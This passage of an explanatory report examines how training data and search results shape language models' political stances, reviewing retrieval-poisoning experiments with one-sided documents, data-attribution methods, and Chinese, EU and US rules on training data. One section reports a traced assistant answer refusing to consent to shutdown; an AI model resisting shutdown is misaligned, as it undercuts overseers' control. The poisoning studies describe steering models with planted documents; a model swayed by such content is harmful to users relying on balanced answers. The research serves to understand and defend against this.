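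### Learning from training data and reading search results

Most chatbots in these audits could search the web. A chatbot that cites a Pravda article has usually just found it through search, and the same model might have no information about the claim with search turned off. A claim learned in training would more likely appear without a citation. Citation counts therefore can't show whether grooming has affected training data, and neither can NewsGuard's 33% or Alyukov's 8%. A better test would compare answers with search on and off, for claims published before and after the model's training data ends.

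Web search isn't a plausible explanation for the main Chinese results. The Llama models had no access to it, and neither did GPT-3.5 in the test with human judges. Web search could affect similar tests of newer chatbots that use it by default.

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *Factual Yet One-Sided* that the amounts of text involved are also very different. They studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds documents and gives them to a model along with the question. They added true but one-sided documents on 42 controversial topics to a collection of about 52,000 documents, then asked Claude Opus 4.8 five questions on each topic without training it further.

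The table shows how far supportive answers outnumbered opposing ones, in percentage points. A negative number means that opposing answers were more common.

| Documents added per topic | Average topic share | All added documents supportive | All added documents opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4% | +11.5 | −12.9 |
| 4 | 11.9% | +23.0 | −19.7 |
| 5 | 14.4% | +29.7 | −23.4 |
| 7 | 18.9% | +37.3 | −32.5 |

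Seven documents per topic were enough to produce a gap of about 70 points between the two versions of the collection. By contrast, Slocum and colleagues typically needed thousands of documents to implant one false claim through training. A few documents have much more influence through search because the model receives only the most relevant pages, which in this experiment meant five per question. In a data void, one network of websites could supply all five.

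The same thing happens with real state media. Li and colleagues gave models articles from a country's state media along with questions about territorial disputes, and the answers moved towards that country's claims. English-language articles, which governments write for foreign readers, had the strongest effect.

Influence through search is easier to correct. Yang and colleagues replaced the top five results with two supportive documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one, and told the model that its sources might be one-sided. At the highest topic share, the lean fell from 37.3 points to 2.4 in one direction and from 32.5 to 1.9 in the other. The warning alone reduced it only to 25.6 and 29.1 points. Balancing the results requires documents on both sides, so it can't help with an invented story that no reliable outlet has covered.

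Pravda text may still reach models through training. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had cited the network's sites as sources, so some of its claims could enter a corpus through pages that developers trust. *TildeOpen LLM* reports removing the network's domains, and others under EU sanctions, from its model's training data and filtering Russian text by topic. The developers knew of no earlier model filtered for state propaganda in this way. Comparing their model with an otherwise identical one trained on the unfiltered text would show whether the network's text affected the model.

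## Tracing a stance back to its documents

The only direct test of whether a source such as the Pravda network caused a model's stance is to retrain the model without it. Few developers could afford to do this for even one large model, and nobody could do it for every stance. Researchers therefore use cheaper forms of data attribution, which is the attempt to trace an output to the training documents behind it. Some count the documents on each side or search for text that matches the answer, but neither method estimates whether those documents caused the answer. Others try to estimate a document's effect on the answer from the model's gradients.

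### Counting political documents

In one of the broadest counts so far, Ceron and colleagues analysed between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six open collections, leaving out code and mathematics subsets. Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, with neutral covering both centrist and non-political text.

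| Collection and model | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3, pretraining) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3, midtraining) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Example dialogues (OLMo 3, post-training) | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Preference data (OLMo 3, post-training) | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2, pretraining) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia, pretraining) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |

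In Dolma 3, the balance between left and right depends on about 6% of the sampled documents. The share that takes a side on any one policy must be even smaller.

The labels contain errors. In a test on news articles that people had already labelled, the two models found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. On a set of documents from Dolma, they found 81% and 89%. If they miss documents at similar rates throughout the corpus, the true ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents in Dolma 3 is about 1.9 to 2.2.

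False positives are harder to assess. About 94% of the corpus is neutral, so mislabelling just 1% of the neutral documents would produce roughly a sixth of all the documents counted as political. The models mislabelled 14% of neutral news articles. Most web pages have nothing to do with politics and should be easier to classify, but the test set from Dolma contained no neutral documents, so it can't be used to measure how often the models mislabel such pages.

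Ceron and colleagues also checked the imbalance by counting pages from 94 large US news outlets. Pages from left-leaning outlets made up 1.09% of Dolma 3, and pages from right-leaning outlets made up 0.20%. This supports the finding that left-leaning pages outnumber right-leaning ones, but not the size of the gap, because 74 of the 94 outlets count as left-leaning. The check also included only pages that the two models had already labelled left or right, so it isn't independent of their errors.

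The overall ratio may not hold on any particular subject. Left-leaning documents dealt more with minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, and right-leaning ones more with taxes, gun laws and Christianity. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026) examined 15 topics in C4, an older web corpus, and found a strong progressive lean on gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion, but a fairly even balance on economic topics. In Ceron's samples, by contrast, all six collections leaned against liberal economic policy, here meaning freer markets. The two studies used different corpora, topics and labelling methods, any of which could explain the disagreement.

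### Comparing the counts with the models' answers

Ceron and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 mini judge whether documents supported or opposed eight policies, such as an expanded welfare state or restrictive migration. They compared the balance of documents on each policy with the trained model's stance in surveys. The correlation averaged 0.88 across seven model-and-collection pairs.

Each correlation is calculated from only eight data points. For Falcon 2, the estimate is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, the estimate is 0.66, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.93. Some of the data points are also uncertain, since two human annotators agreed closely on whether documents supported environmental protection but only moderately on whether they supported restrictive financial policy.

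A high correlation between a model's stances and those in its training data doesn't mean the stances are equally strong. If every stance in the model were half as strong as in the data, the correlation would still be 1.

The larger difficulty is that the four pretraining collections resemble each other, with an average correlation of 0.96 between their stances. Let *A* be a model's stances, *B* the stances in its own corpus and *C* those in a corpus it never saw. The correlations must satisfy

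$$r_{AC} \ge r_{AB}\,r_{BC} - \sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}$$

The model has a correlation of 0.88 with its own corpus, and the two corpora have a correlation of 0.96 with each other, so the model's correlation with the unseen corpus must be between 0.71 and 0.98. The result therefore shows that these models lean the same way as English web text in general, but we can't use it to trace a model's stance to the particular documents it read.

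OLMo 3's developers released the data for each stage of training, so the stages can be compared. The model's stances pointed in the same direction at every stage, although the base model's were weak and two of the eight were not statistically significant. On five policies, the example dialogues were more one-sided than the pretraining data, yet the correlation between model and data rose only from 0.91 at the end of pretraining to 0.96 after training on those dialogues. Ceron and colleagues conclude that the model already matched the data after pretraining.

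That is plausible, but it doesn't show which stage of training produced the finished assistant's stance. The pretraining and post-training data favored the same stance, so either could have produced the same answers. In Bhatia's experiments, a different set of fine-tuning examples was enough to change a model's stances substantially.

The results for law and order fit a causal role for the data somewhat better, since this policy had the weakest stance in both the documents and the models' answers. An earlier study, *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025), used experts' keywords to retrieve documents about US Supreme Court cases from open corpora. Ceron and colleagues report that it also found a strong correlation. They describe their own results as associations and don't claim that changing the data would change the models in proportion.

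### Searching for matching text

Text matching starts from a single answer instead of a whole corpus. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds phrases in a model's answer that also appear word for word in the model's training data. It searches all 4.6 trillion tokens used to train one of the OLMo 2 models and takes about 4.5 seconds per answer.

The search is fast because the software has already sorted every position in the text by the words that follow it, which puts all copies of a phrase next to each other in one list. It can then find a phrase by repeatedly halving the list, which would take about 42 steps for a single list of this size.

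For each answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest phrases that match training documents and keeps those whose words are least likely to occur together by chance. It keeps about 23 phrases from an answer of average length. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each phrase and ranks them by how many important words they share with the question and answer. A language model rated the relevance of the top document at 1.82 on average, on a scale from 0 to 3.

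This works well for a slogan or a distinctive sentence. It is less useful for a stance, because the selected phrases, though long and rare, may have nothing to do with the side the model took. Pages arguing for and against a carbon tax can contain the same sentence about how the tax works.

Rewording also breaks the match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code after changing the names of variables and functions. For passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than the paper's own method at ranking the true source. Two columnists who make the same argument in their own words would share even less matching text.

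Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the answer. A match shows that the model had the opportunity to learn a phrase, but the model might have produced the same phrase without that document. The official Chinese phrases that Waight's team found in commercial models also show that those models had the opportunity to learn them.

### Estimating a document's effect from gradients

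Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate how a model would change if one more document entered its training data. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give the standard formula for the influence of a document *z* on some measurable quantity *f*:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla f(\theta^\star)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta^\star)$$

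Here *θ*\* stands for the trained model's parameters, and *L* is the model's loss on the document. To study a stance, researchers could define *f* as the difference in log-probability between a supportive answer and an opposing one.

The gradient ∇*L* is the direction in which moving the parameters makes the document less predictable, and the minus sign reverses it. The Hessian, *H*, measures how sharply the loss on the whole corpus rises as the parameters move in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse reduces movement in directions where that loss rises sharply. ∇*f* converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the answer. Dividing the result by the number of training documents, *N*, gives the estimated effect of adding one copy of the document.

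Suppose, for example, that a model's only parameter is the average of the 100 numbers it was trained on, which is 50. If the number 80 is added to the training data, the formula predicts that the average will rise by (80 − 50)/100, or 0.30. The true rise is 0.297.

Language models fit the formula's assumptions much less well. The formula assumes that training reached the single best setting of the parameters, but developers stop training earlier, and many settings work about equally well. Grosse and colleagues note that influence functions match the results of retraining poorly in neural networks. Influence functions more accurately estimate the effect of a small adjustment to the finished model that keeps its parameters and predictions close to their original values.

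The calculation is also enormous, because the Hessian of a model with 52 billion parameters has 52 billion rows and columns. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation that replaces it with much smaller matrices for each layer. This let them study models up to that size, when the previous limit was 300 million parameters. They could still search only a fraction of the pretraining corpus. Some of the answers they traced came from a fine-tuned assistant, but they calculated influence only for pretrained models.

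They found that influence was spread over many passages, and that no small group of documents was responsible for a typical answer. Influence fell to almost nothing when the phrases related to the answer came before those related to the prompt. A page where the verdict comes before the name of the policy might therefore get almost no score for a question that starts with the policy.

### Stating a fact and teaching it

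Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, extended gradient methods to an entire pretraining corpus. Their method, TrackStar, reduces the gradient for each passage from billions of numbers to 65,536. It then scores a passage *z* against a question and its answer, *q*, by the similarity of their gradients:

$$\text{score}(z,q) = \frac{G(z)\cdot G(q)}{\lVert G(z)\rVert\,\lVert G(q)\rVert}$$

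*G* is the reduced gradient after corrections that include an approximate Hessian. Dividing by the lengths of these gradient vectors keeps long, unusual passages from dominating every list. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens, the stored gradients of 365 million passages took up 87 terabytes.

Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with a keyword search and with a search that compares the meanings of texts. For each fact, they checked whether any of the top ten passages stated it. They also trained the finished model for one more step on each top passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

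| Method | Facts stated in a top-ten passage | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Word search | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
| Search by meaning | 82.6% | 0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

The passages that state a fact most clearly are often different from those that most affect the model. For example, the model correctly gave "Addis Ababa" as the place where Alemayehu Shumye died, but the passage TrackStar ranked as most influential was about a different man named Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the city from the name. The clearest passages and the most influential ones overlapped more in larger and better-trained models.

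The documents that shape a model's stance on an issue may not discuss that issue. A model could generate text opposing a policy because it has learned how a certain kind of writer treats related policies. A search for articles about the policy would then miss much of the cause.

TrackStar also found fewer passages stating a fact when that fact was extremely common. One likely reason is that the model learned such facts early in training, so further examples produce very small gradients in the finished model. A stance that a model learned early and firmly could be hard to trace for the same reason.

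### Retraining without the documents

Retraining measures the effect that the other methods estimate. Researchers delete some documents, train a new model in the same way, and compare the two models' answers. They need several runs of each version, because two models trained on the same data can differ by chance. Doing this for each of TrackStar's 365 million passages would be impractical, so researchers either delete large groups of documents or use tiny models.

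Kandpal's team and Tice's team both deleted large groups of documents, respectively those relevant to trivia questions and most discussion of AI. Tice's experiment is close to a retraining test of a stance, but the team removed both favourable and unfavourable text, so the results can't show which of the deleted documents mattered.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues used retraining to check several attribution methods in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026). They trained a small model on 2 million tokens of old books and had it write sentences. For each sentence, they removed the 20, 50 or 100 passages that a method ranked highest, then trained the model again from scratch. Removing the passages chosen by their own method made the sentences less predictable to the retrained model than removing those chosen by TrackStar or by searches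 for similar text. They had the resources to test only four sentences.

### Why a stance is harder to trace than a fact

The invented corpus from the start of this report had 9,000 documents on one side of a dispute and 1,000 on the other. If a model matches those shares, it gives the larger side a probability *q* of 0.9. With *a* documents for that side and *b* against it, removing one supporting document lowers *q* by about

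$$\frac{\partial q}{\partial a} = \frac{b}{(a+b)^2} = 0.00001$$

This is a thousandth of a percentage point, far too small to detect among the chance differences between training runs. But a minor poet's birthplace might appear in only 20 documents, so each would supply 5% of the model's exposure to it.

Adding up the small effects doesn't solve the problem. The sum over all 9,000 documents is

$$a \cdot \frac{b}{(a+b)^2} = q(1-q) = 0.09$$

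Yet deleting all 9,000 would lower *q* from 0.9 to 0. The sum is a tenth of the true effect because deleting any one document barely changes *q* while the other 8,999 remain. The more one-sided the corpus is, the more this kind of sum understates the combined effect of the majority documents. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) note more generally in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that the scores of individual documents don't add up to the effect of a group.

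Berdoz and colleagues found a similar contrast between facts and style. For factual sentences from a model trained on Wikipedia, one training step on the top-ranked passage changed the sentence's likelihood by 134%, and one step on the top 20 passages changed it by 77%. For sentences in the style of an author, the changes were 98% for the top passage and 471% for the top 20. Random passages also changed the likelihood of the stylistic sentences by about 50%, so these measurements are noisy, but the influence on style was clearly spread over more passages. A political stance is probably more like a style than like a fact such as a birthplace.

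Toxic language is another diffuse tendency. Matlin and colleagues describe how Coalson's team tried to trace it in a model with 160 million parameters. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores cut toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents cut it by a third but made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

Whole documents were the wrong unit to score because their scores mixed toxic passages with common function words and with odd words in harmless text. When Coalson's team used the scores to pick out short clusters of words, about 2% of all tokens, and penalised the model for learning them, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10. Slanted phrases in otherwise neutral articles might need the same approach, but the team did not test political text.

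### How reliable the estimates are

Some newer methods replay the record of a training run to follow one example's effect through every later step. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, compared such estimates with the results of retraining without the example. Existing formulas assumed plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter and carries over information from earlier steps.

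Correcting this mismatch raised the rank correlation with the true effects from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2 at the lowest learning rate tested. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, it rose from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest learning rate and from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest. Deng and colleagues found that errors grow with the learning rate and the number of training steps after the example. Documents from early in a long pretraining run are therefore probably the hardest to score accurately.

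Different attribution methods also rank documents differently. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods on fine-tuned models. They tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same family, such as two gradient methods. Between families, it exceeded 65% only when one method was based on shared words and the other on similar meaning.

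If a publisher is accused of slanting a model, the publisher and the accuser might each find a method that supports their case, and Schoenegger and Roth warn about this kind of selective choice. Their results don't show which family of methods is right, because they compared the methods with each other and not with retraining.

The same method can do well in one test and badly in another. TrackStar was better than word search at finding influential passages in Chang's experiments, but in Berdoz's Wikipedia test it did little better than picking passages at random. Berdoz and colleagues left out one of TrackStar's corrections and used much smaller models than Chang did, which may explain part of the difference.

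### Attempts to trace an attitude

Grosse and colleagues traced an answer in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down, which expresses something like an attitude. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer is reluctant to part from its crew. This suggests that larger models draw on text with a similar theme even when the words differ. However, the evidence is one example from a partial search, and it was not confirmed by retraining.

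The closest study of a contested subject is *Small edits, large models* (Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck, 2026). It traced 125 edits in which a group of volunteers added sourced material on animal welfare, such as cage-free eggs, to Wikipedia articles on restaurants, supermarkets, politicians and other subjects. In a set of 72 sections, half about animal welfare and half from other parts of the same articles, the welfare sections filled 68% of TrackStar's top five places for questions about welfare, compared with 52% for general questions about the same companies and people.

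Brazilek and colleagues then fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 118 of the edited passages and 118 unrelated Wikipedia passages. They estimated each passage's influence by tracing back through the whole fine-tuning run. In all five runs, each with a different training order, the ten passages with the most influence on welfare questions were all edited passages. A model trained only on the edited passages was 32% better at predicting animal-welfare text than one trained only on the unrelated passages.

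These results show that text about animal welfare helps a model predict text about animal welfare. The study never measured whether the model became more favourable to animals, so it doesn't show a change of stance. The fine-tuning set also had no welfare text by other writers, so the volunteers' wording may have made no difference.

Brazilek and colleagues, who work with animal-welfare organisations, go further and argue that the edits have already shaped the leading commercial models. They estimate that the effect would be only two to five times weaker in those models, partly because developers give Wikipedia extra weight. But they measured the effect in a model fine-tuned on 236 passages, half of them from the edits. Their estimate compares the sizes of two pretraining corpora and leaves out the much larger difference between 236 passages and the billions of documents in a pretraining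 corpus.

The most influential edits gave concrete details, such as a dated promise to stop using eggs from caged hens. Short statements of a politician's position ranked low. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) found that training on text asserting a view shifted how models reasoned about animal welfare more than training on text describing facts. The two findings are compatible if concrete details help a model predict text on a subject while assertions do more to change its stance. A ranking based on prediction would then fail to identify the documents that most changed the model's stance.

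### Using attribution to choose what to test

Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution is most useful for suggesting properties of text that researchers can test on new data. Knowing which documents contributed to a behaviour doesn't establish why they did, or whether changing the data would help. A document that taught a model something may have little effect if the model is trained on it again.

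A ranking might suggest that opinion columns affect a stance more than news reports do. Researchers could then train small models with different amounts of each and see whether the stance changes. This would take much less compute than retraining a large model, and it would test an explanation that might also hold for other corpora.

These methods require access that outsiders rarely have. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) tried to attribute a model's outputs without access to the model. Scores from a substitute model were informative when it had the same general architecture as the original, even if its size differed. The scores did not match when the substitute's architecture was chosen at random, even when the researchers trained the substitute to imitate the original's outputs.

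Even untrained models produced somewhat informative scores, which suggests that the scores partly reflect similarities between texts, not only what a model learned from them.

Zhang and colleagues assumed throughout that the investigator has the training data. For models such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, only the developers have it, so nobody else could use these methods to trace a stance.

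## What existing rules on training data measure

A government that wants to influence what models say can regulate training data without tracing answers back to specific training documents. It can cap the share of some kind of content or require a minimum share. It can also make developers disclose what they trained on, or it can test the finished model's answers and leave the choice of data to the developer. China's rules combine caps, a minimum share and output tests. The European Union relies more on disclosure, and the United States has set conditions for the models that federal agencies buy.

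The main Chinese text is GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it in full into English as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The standard mainly covers services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it, along with government institutes and universities.

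### The 5% limit on each source

Before collecting data from a source, a provider must check a random sample for "illegal and unhealthy information", and must not collect from the source if more than 5% of the content contains it. After collection, the provider must sample the collected data and must not train on any source that exceeds 5%. A source can be a web domain, a company that supplies data, or an open dataset.

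The 5% is therefore a share of each source, which differs from both corpus share and topic share. Suppose 40,000 of a news site's 1 million pages contain prohibited content, as do 10 of a blog's 100 pages. The news site passes at 4% and the blog fails at 10%, although the news site has 4,000 times as many prohibited pages. If the provider obtained both sites in one open dataset, the dataset could count as a single source, and all of it, including the blog, would pass at about 4%.

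The standard leaves much of the measurement to the provider. It sets no sample size for testing a source, and it allows checks by people, keywords or an automatic classifier. It doesn't specify whether to count pages, sentences or tokens. One prohibited sentence in a long article could therefore make the whole article count as prohibited, or count as only a tiny fraction of the text.

### What counts towards the limit

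An appendix lists 29 types of risk in four groups, and content with any of them counts towards the 5%.

| Group | Types | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, pornography, false and harmful information |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or occupation |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets |
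| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Damaging someone's reputation, invading privacy |

One limit applies to all 29 types combined, so a site where 3% of pages are pornographic and another 3% are pirated novels would fail the source test even if it had no political content. A site where 4% of pages call for the overthrow of the government would pass.

Some of the political types cover only one side of a dispute. For example, content that harms China's image counts towards the limit, but no entry covers content that flatters it. Other entries are broad, such as any other content that laws or administrative regulations prohibit, so two providers could reach different percentages for the same source.

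### Filtering and labelled data

Even if a source passes the test, the provider must filter all training data before use and remove prohibited content, using methods such as keywords, classifiers and manual checks. If 4% of a source is prohibited, the provider may use the source but is supposed to remove that 4%.

The standard is stricter about annotated data, which people or software have labelled for training. For data that teaches a model to do tasks, the provider must check a sample from every batch by hand. Annotators must redo a batch if the labels are inaccurate, and the provider must discard the whole batch if the check finds any prohibited content. For data that teaches a model to answer safely, at least one person other than the annotator must approve each item.

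Providers must also test their models regularly for backdoors and deal with any they find, for example by fine-tuning. This rule applies to the trained model, so providers can follow it without finding the planted documents.

### Combining foreign and domestic sources

Providers must use several sources for each language and for each type of data, such as text or images. A provider that uses foreign data must also combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard gives no figure for this.

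"Foreign" here means from outside mainland China, and CSET's translator notes that the term includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan. The rule classifies data by where it comes from, regardless of language, so a Chinese-language newspaper from Taiwan would count as foreign, and an English-language website published in Beijing would presumably count as domestic.

The suggested way to check this rule is to look at the provider's records. The provider passes if it used no foreign data, or if each batch of training data had a reasonable mix of domestic and foreign data, so an entirely foreign corpus would fail.

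### Testing the whole corpus and the outputs

Appendix B describes how to test the training data as a whole and the finished model.

| What the assessor tests | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% free of listed risks |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% free of listed risks |
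| Answers to risky questions, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of listed risks |
| Answers to risky questions, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Training data can pass the manual check even if 160 items in a sample of 4,000 contain prohibited content. This 4% limit, like the 2% limit for the software check, applies to all text left in the training data after filtering. The 5% limit applies to each source separately.

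The tests of answers use a bank of at least 2,000 questions, which must cover every language the service supports. They cover 31 types of risk, including two extra types for sensitive uses such as medical advice: seriously inaccurate answers and unhelpful answers. The bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 types in the political and discrimination groups, and at least 20 for each of the others.

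The 90% pass rate for outputs is also a requirement in the standard's main text. It applies to the model's output before any further processing, so a provider can't meet it by filtering out bad answers before they reach the user.

A provider cannot pass by making its model avoid politics altogether, because the refusal tests must include questions that the model should answer on China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". But none of these tests measures a model's stance, because an answer passes if it contains none of the listed risks. The standard also calls for providers to bring answers closer to scientific common knowledge and "mainstream perception", but sets no score for this.

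### How the requirements changed

Three public documents preceded the standard. The first was a draft from October 2023, which CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023). A technical document replaced it in February 2024, and CSET translated that as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A draft of the national standard followed in May 2024. AGORA, a public archive of AI policies, holds a copy under the title *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024).

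| | October 2023 draft | February 2024 document | May 2024 draft | Final standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source with over 5% prohibited content | Blacklisted | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Mix of foreign and domestic data | Always | If foreign data is used | If foreign data is used | If foreign data is used |
| Specific ban on training with information blocked in China | Yes | Yes | No | No |
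| 96% and 98% pass rates for training data | Required | Required | For reference | For reference |
| 90% pass rate for outputs | Required | Required | For reference | Required |

The 5% figure stayed the same in all four texts, and none of them gives a reason for it. CSET read the October 2023 rule on mixing sources as a requirement to use more foreign-language text. From February 2024, the rule applied only to providers that needed foreign data, so it no longer required anyone to use such data.

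The pass rates for the training data became less binding. The Chinese text of the final standard labels Appendix B as informative, so its methods are optional. The appendix also increased the manual check from 4,000 items across the whole corpus in earlier versions to 4,000 of each type. The drafters moved the output pass rate to an appendix in May 2024, but the final standard made it a requirement again.

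Two early rules were dropped. One specifically banned information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules, although some of that information would still fall under the 29 types. The other required companies that build on another developer's model to choose one already filed with the regulator.

### Legal status and enforcement

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard, which isn't legally binding by itself. The binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the government issued in 2023. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* described the October 2023 draft as a supporting document with more specific and practical requirements than the Measures.

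The standard matters in practice largely because of the filing process. Under the February 2024 document, a company that filed a service with the regulator had to assess the service, or hire someone else to do so, and submit a report. If the company did its own assessment, its legal representative and the people responsible for the safety and legal parts of the assessment had to sign the report, although one person could sign in two roles. A company that failed a requirement could explain how other measures achieved the same effect. The final standard leaves out these reporting rules but, according to its introduction, supports filing, testing and evaluation.

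The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports that 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing by 31 October 2026, including 133 in September and October. Another 955 applications running on already filed models had completed a simpler registration. The notice does not give the number of failed filings or any results from checks on training data.

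Most of what is known about enforcement concerns model outputs. Euronews (2024) reported that officials would test models on political topics and questions about President Xi Jinping. One company told the *Financial Times* that its model failed the first round for unclear reasons and passed after some "guessing and adjusting". This happened before the final standard existed, but it suggests that a company may not learn which requirement its model failed.

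According to a *Wall Street Journal* report reprinted by the Indian newspaper *Mint*, the rules Beijing formalised in November 2025 were meant to ensure that companies filter politically sensitive content from training data and that chatbots pass an ideological test before release. The authorities also said they had removed 960,000 illegal or harmful AI-generated texts, images and videos in three months. That figure counts material people had made with AI, so it doesn't measure how often regulators inspect training data.

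Chinese officials may not want to enforce every rule strictly. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) cited the *Journal*'s finding that some were reluctant to regulate too much, in case China fell behind. CSET says it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, because Chinese AI companies compete intensely and release models quickly.

### The companion standard and its 1% floor

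A second standard, GB/T 45652-2025, took effect on the same day and covers only data for pretraining and fine-tuning. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2025) translates a draft from spring 2024 and notes that CSET had not yet seen a public copy of the final text. The full Chinese text is now public on the website of MLex, a regulatory news service.

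The final version differs a lot from the draft. It adds the 5% limit and a requirement that providers training on foreign data include a "reasonable proportion" of domestic data in the same training batch, again without giving a figure.

It also requires each type of data to come from several sources, with each source supplying at least 1% of that type. Text in each language counts as a separate type, as do code, images, audio and video. This prevents a provider from meeting the diversity rule by adding a few pages from a second source to a corpus that comes almost entirely from the first.

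The effect of the 1% floor depends on what counts as a source. At most 100 sources can each make up 1% or more of a corpus, but a web corpus may draw on millions of domains. If each domain counted as a source, no such corpus could comply. Even Wikipedia would make up far less than 1% of a corpus like Olmo 3's. The rule is workable if a whole crawl or open dataset counts as one source, as GB/T 45654 allows. But then a provider could meet the floor with two large web crawls that contain mostly the same pages.

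This minimum applies to every source, regardless of its nationality or viewpoint. Neither Chinese standard requires a minimum percentage of domestic, Chinese-language or pro-government text.

The main standard gives the 96% and 98% pass rates only for reference, but GB/T 45652 includes them in its body as part of its compliance test. However, its manual sample is smaller, at 4,000 items from all the training data combined.

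Other provisions cover where data came from and whether someone has tampered with it. Providers must record the source of each item, including the web address if it came from a website. They must also assess whether the data is truthful, though the standard gives no method for this. It recommends checking for poisoned data, which can make a model worse overall or cause wrong answers to particular inputs. The poisoning check is optional in the compliance test.

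### Disclosure in the European Union

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of what they trained on. The Act sets no percentage for any kind of content or viewpoint in training data. The summary requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

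Under the European Commission's July 2025 template for the summary, developers report the main datasets they used and broad ranges for the amount of text, imagery and other data. For scraped websites, they must list the 10% of domains that supplied the most content, with a lower requirement for small companies. Readers can therefore learn that a newspaper's site was in the corpus. Developers don't have to report how the documents divide on any dispute, or how many times training repeated each one.

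Article 10 of the Act goes further, but only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Their training data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Developers must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination or harm people's health, safety or rights. Because the standard depends on the system's purpose, a dataset that is representative enough for screening nurses in Portugal may not be for screening drivers in Finland. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

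### Neutral outputs in US federal purchasing

The United States took a different approach with Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025. It told federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it should not skew its answers in favour of what the order calls ideological dogmas. The order's main example of these is diversity, equity and inclusion. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on putting these principles into contracts.

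The order applies to what agencies buy and doesn't regulate models sold to the public. Unlike the Chinese standard, it sets no pass rate for answers, and it doesn't limit the make-up of training data. Vendors can show compliance partly by disclosing information such as a model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user's question.

The neutrality principle also depends on intent, since it bars developers only from having "intentionally encode[d]" partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order doesn't make clear whether leaving in place a stance the model learned from ordinary web text counts as encoding it intentionally.

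## Whether percentage limits can control a model's stances

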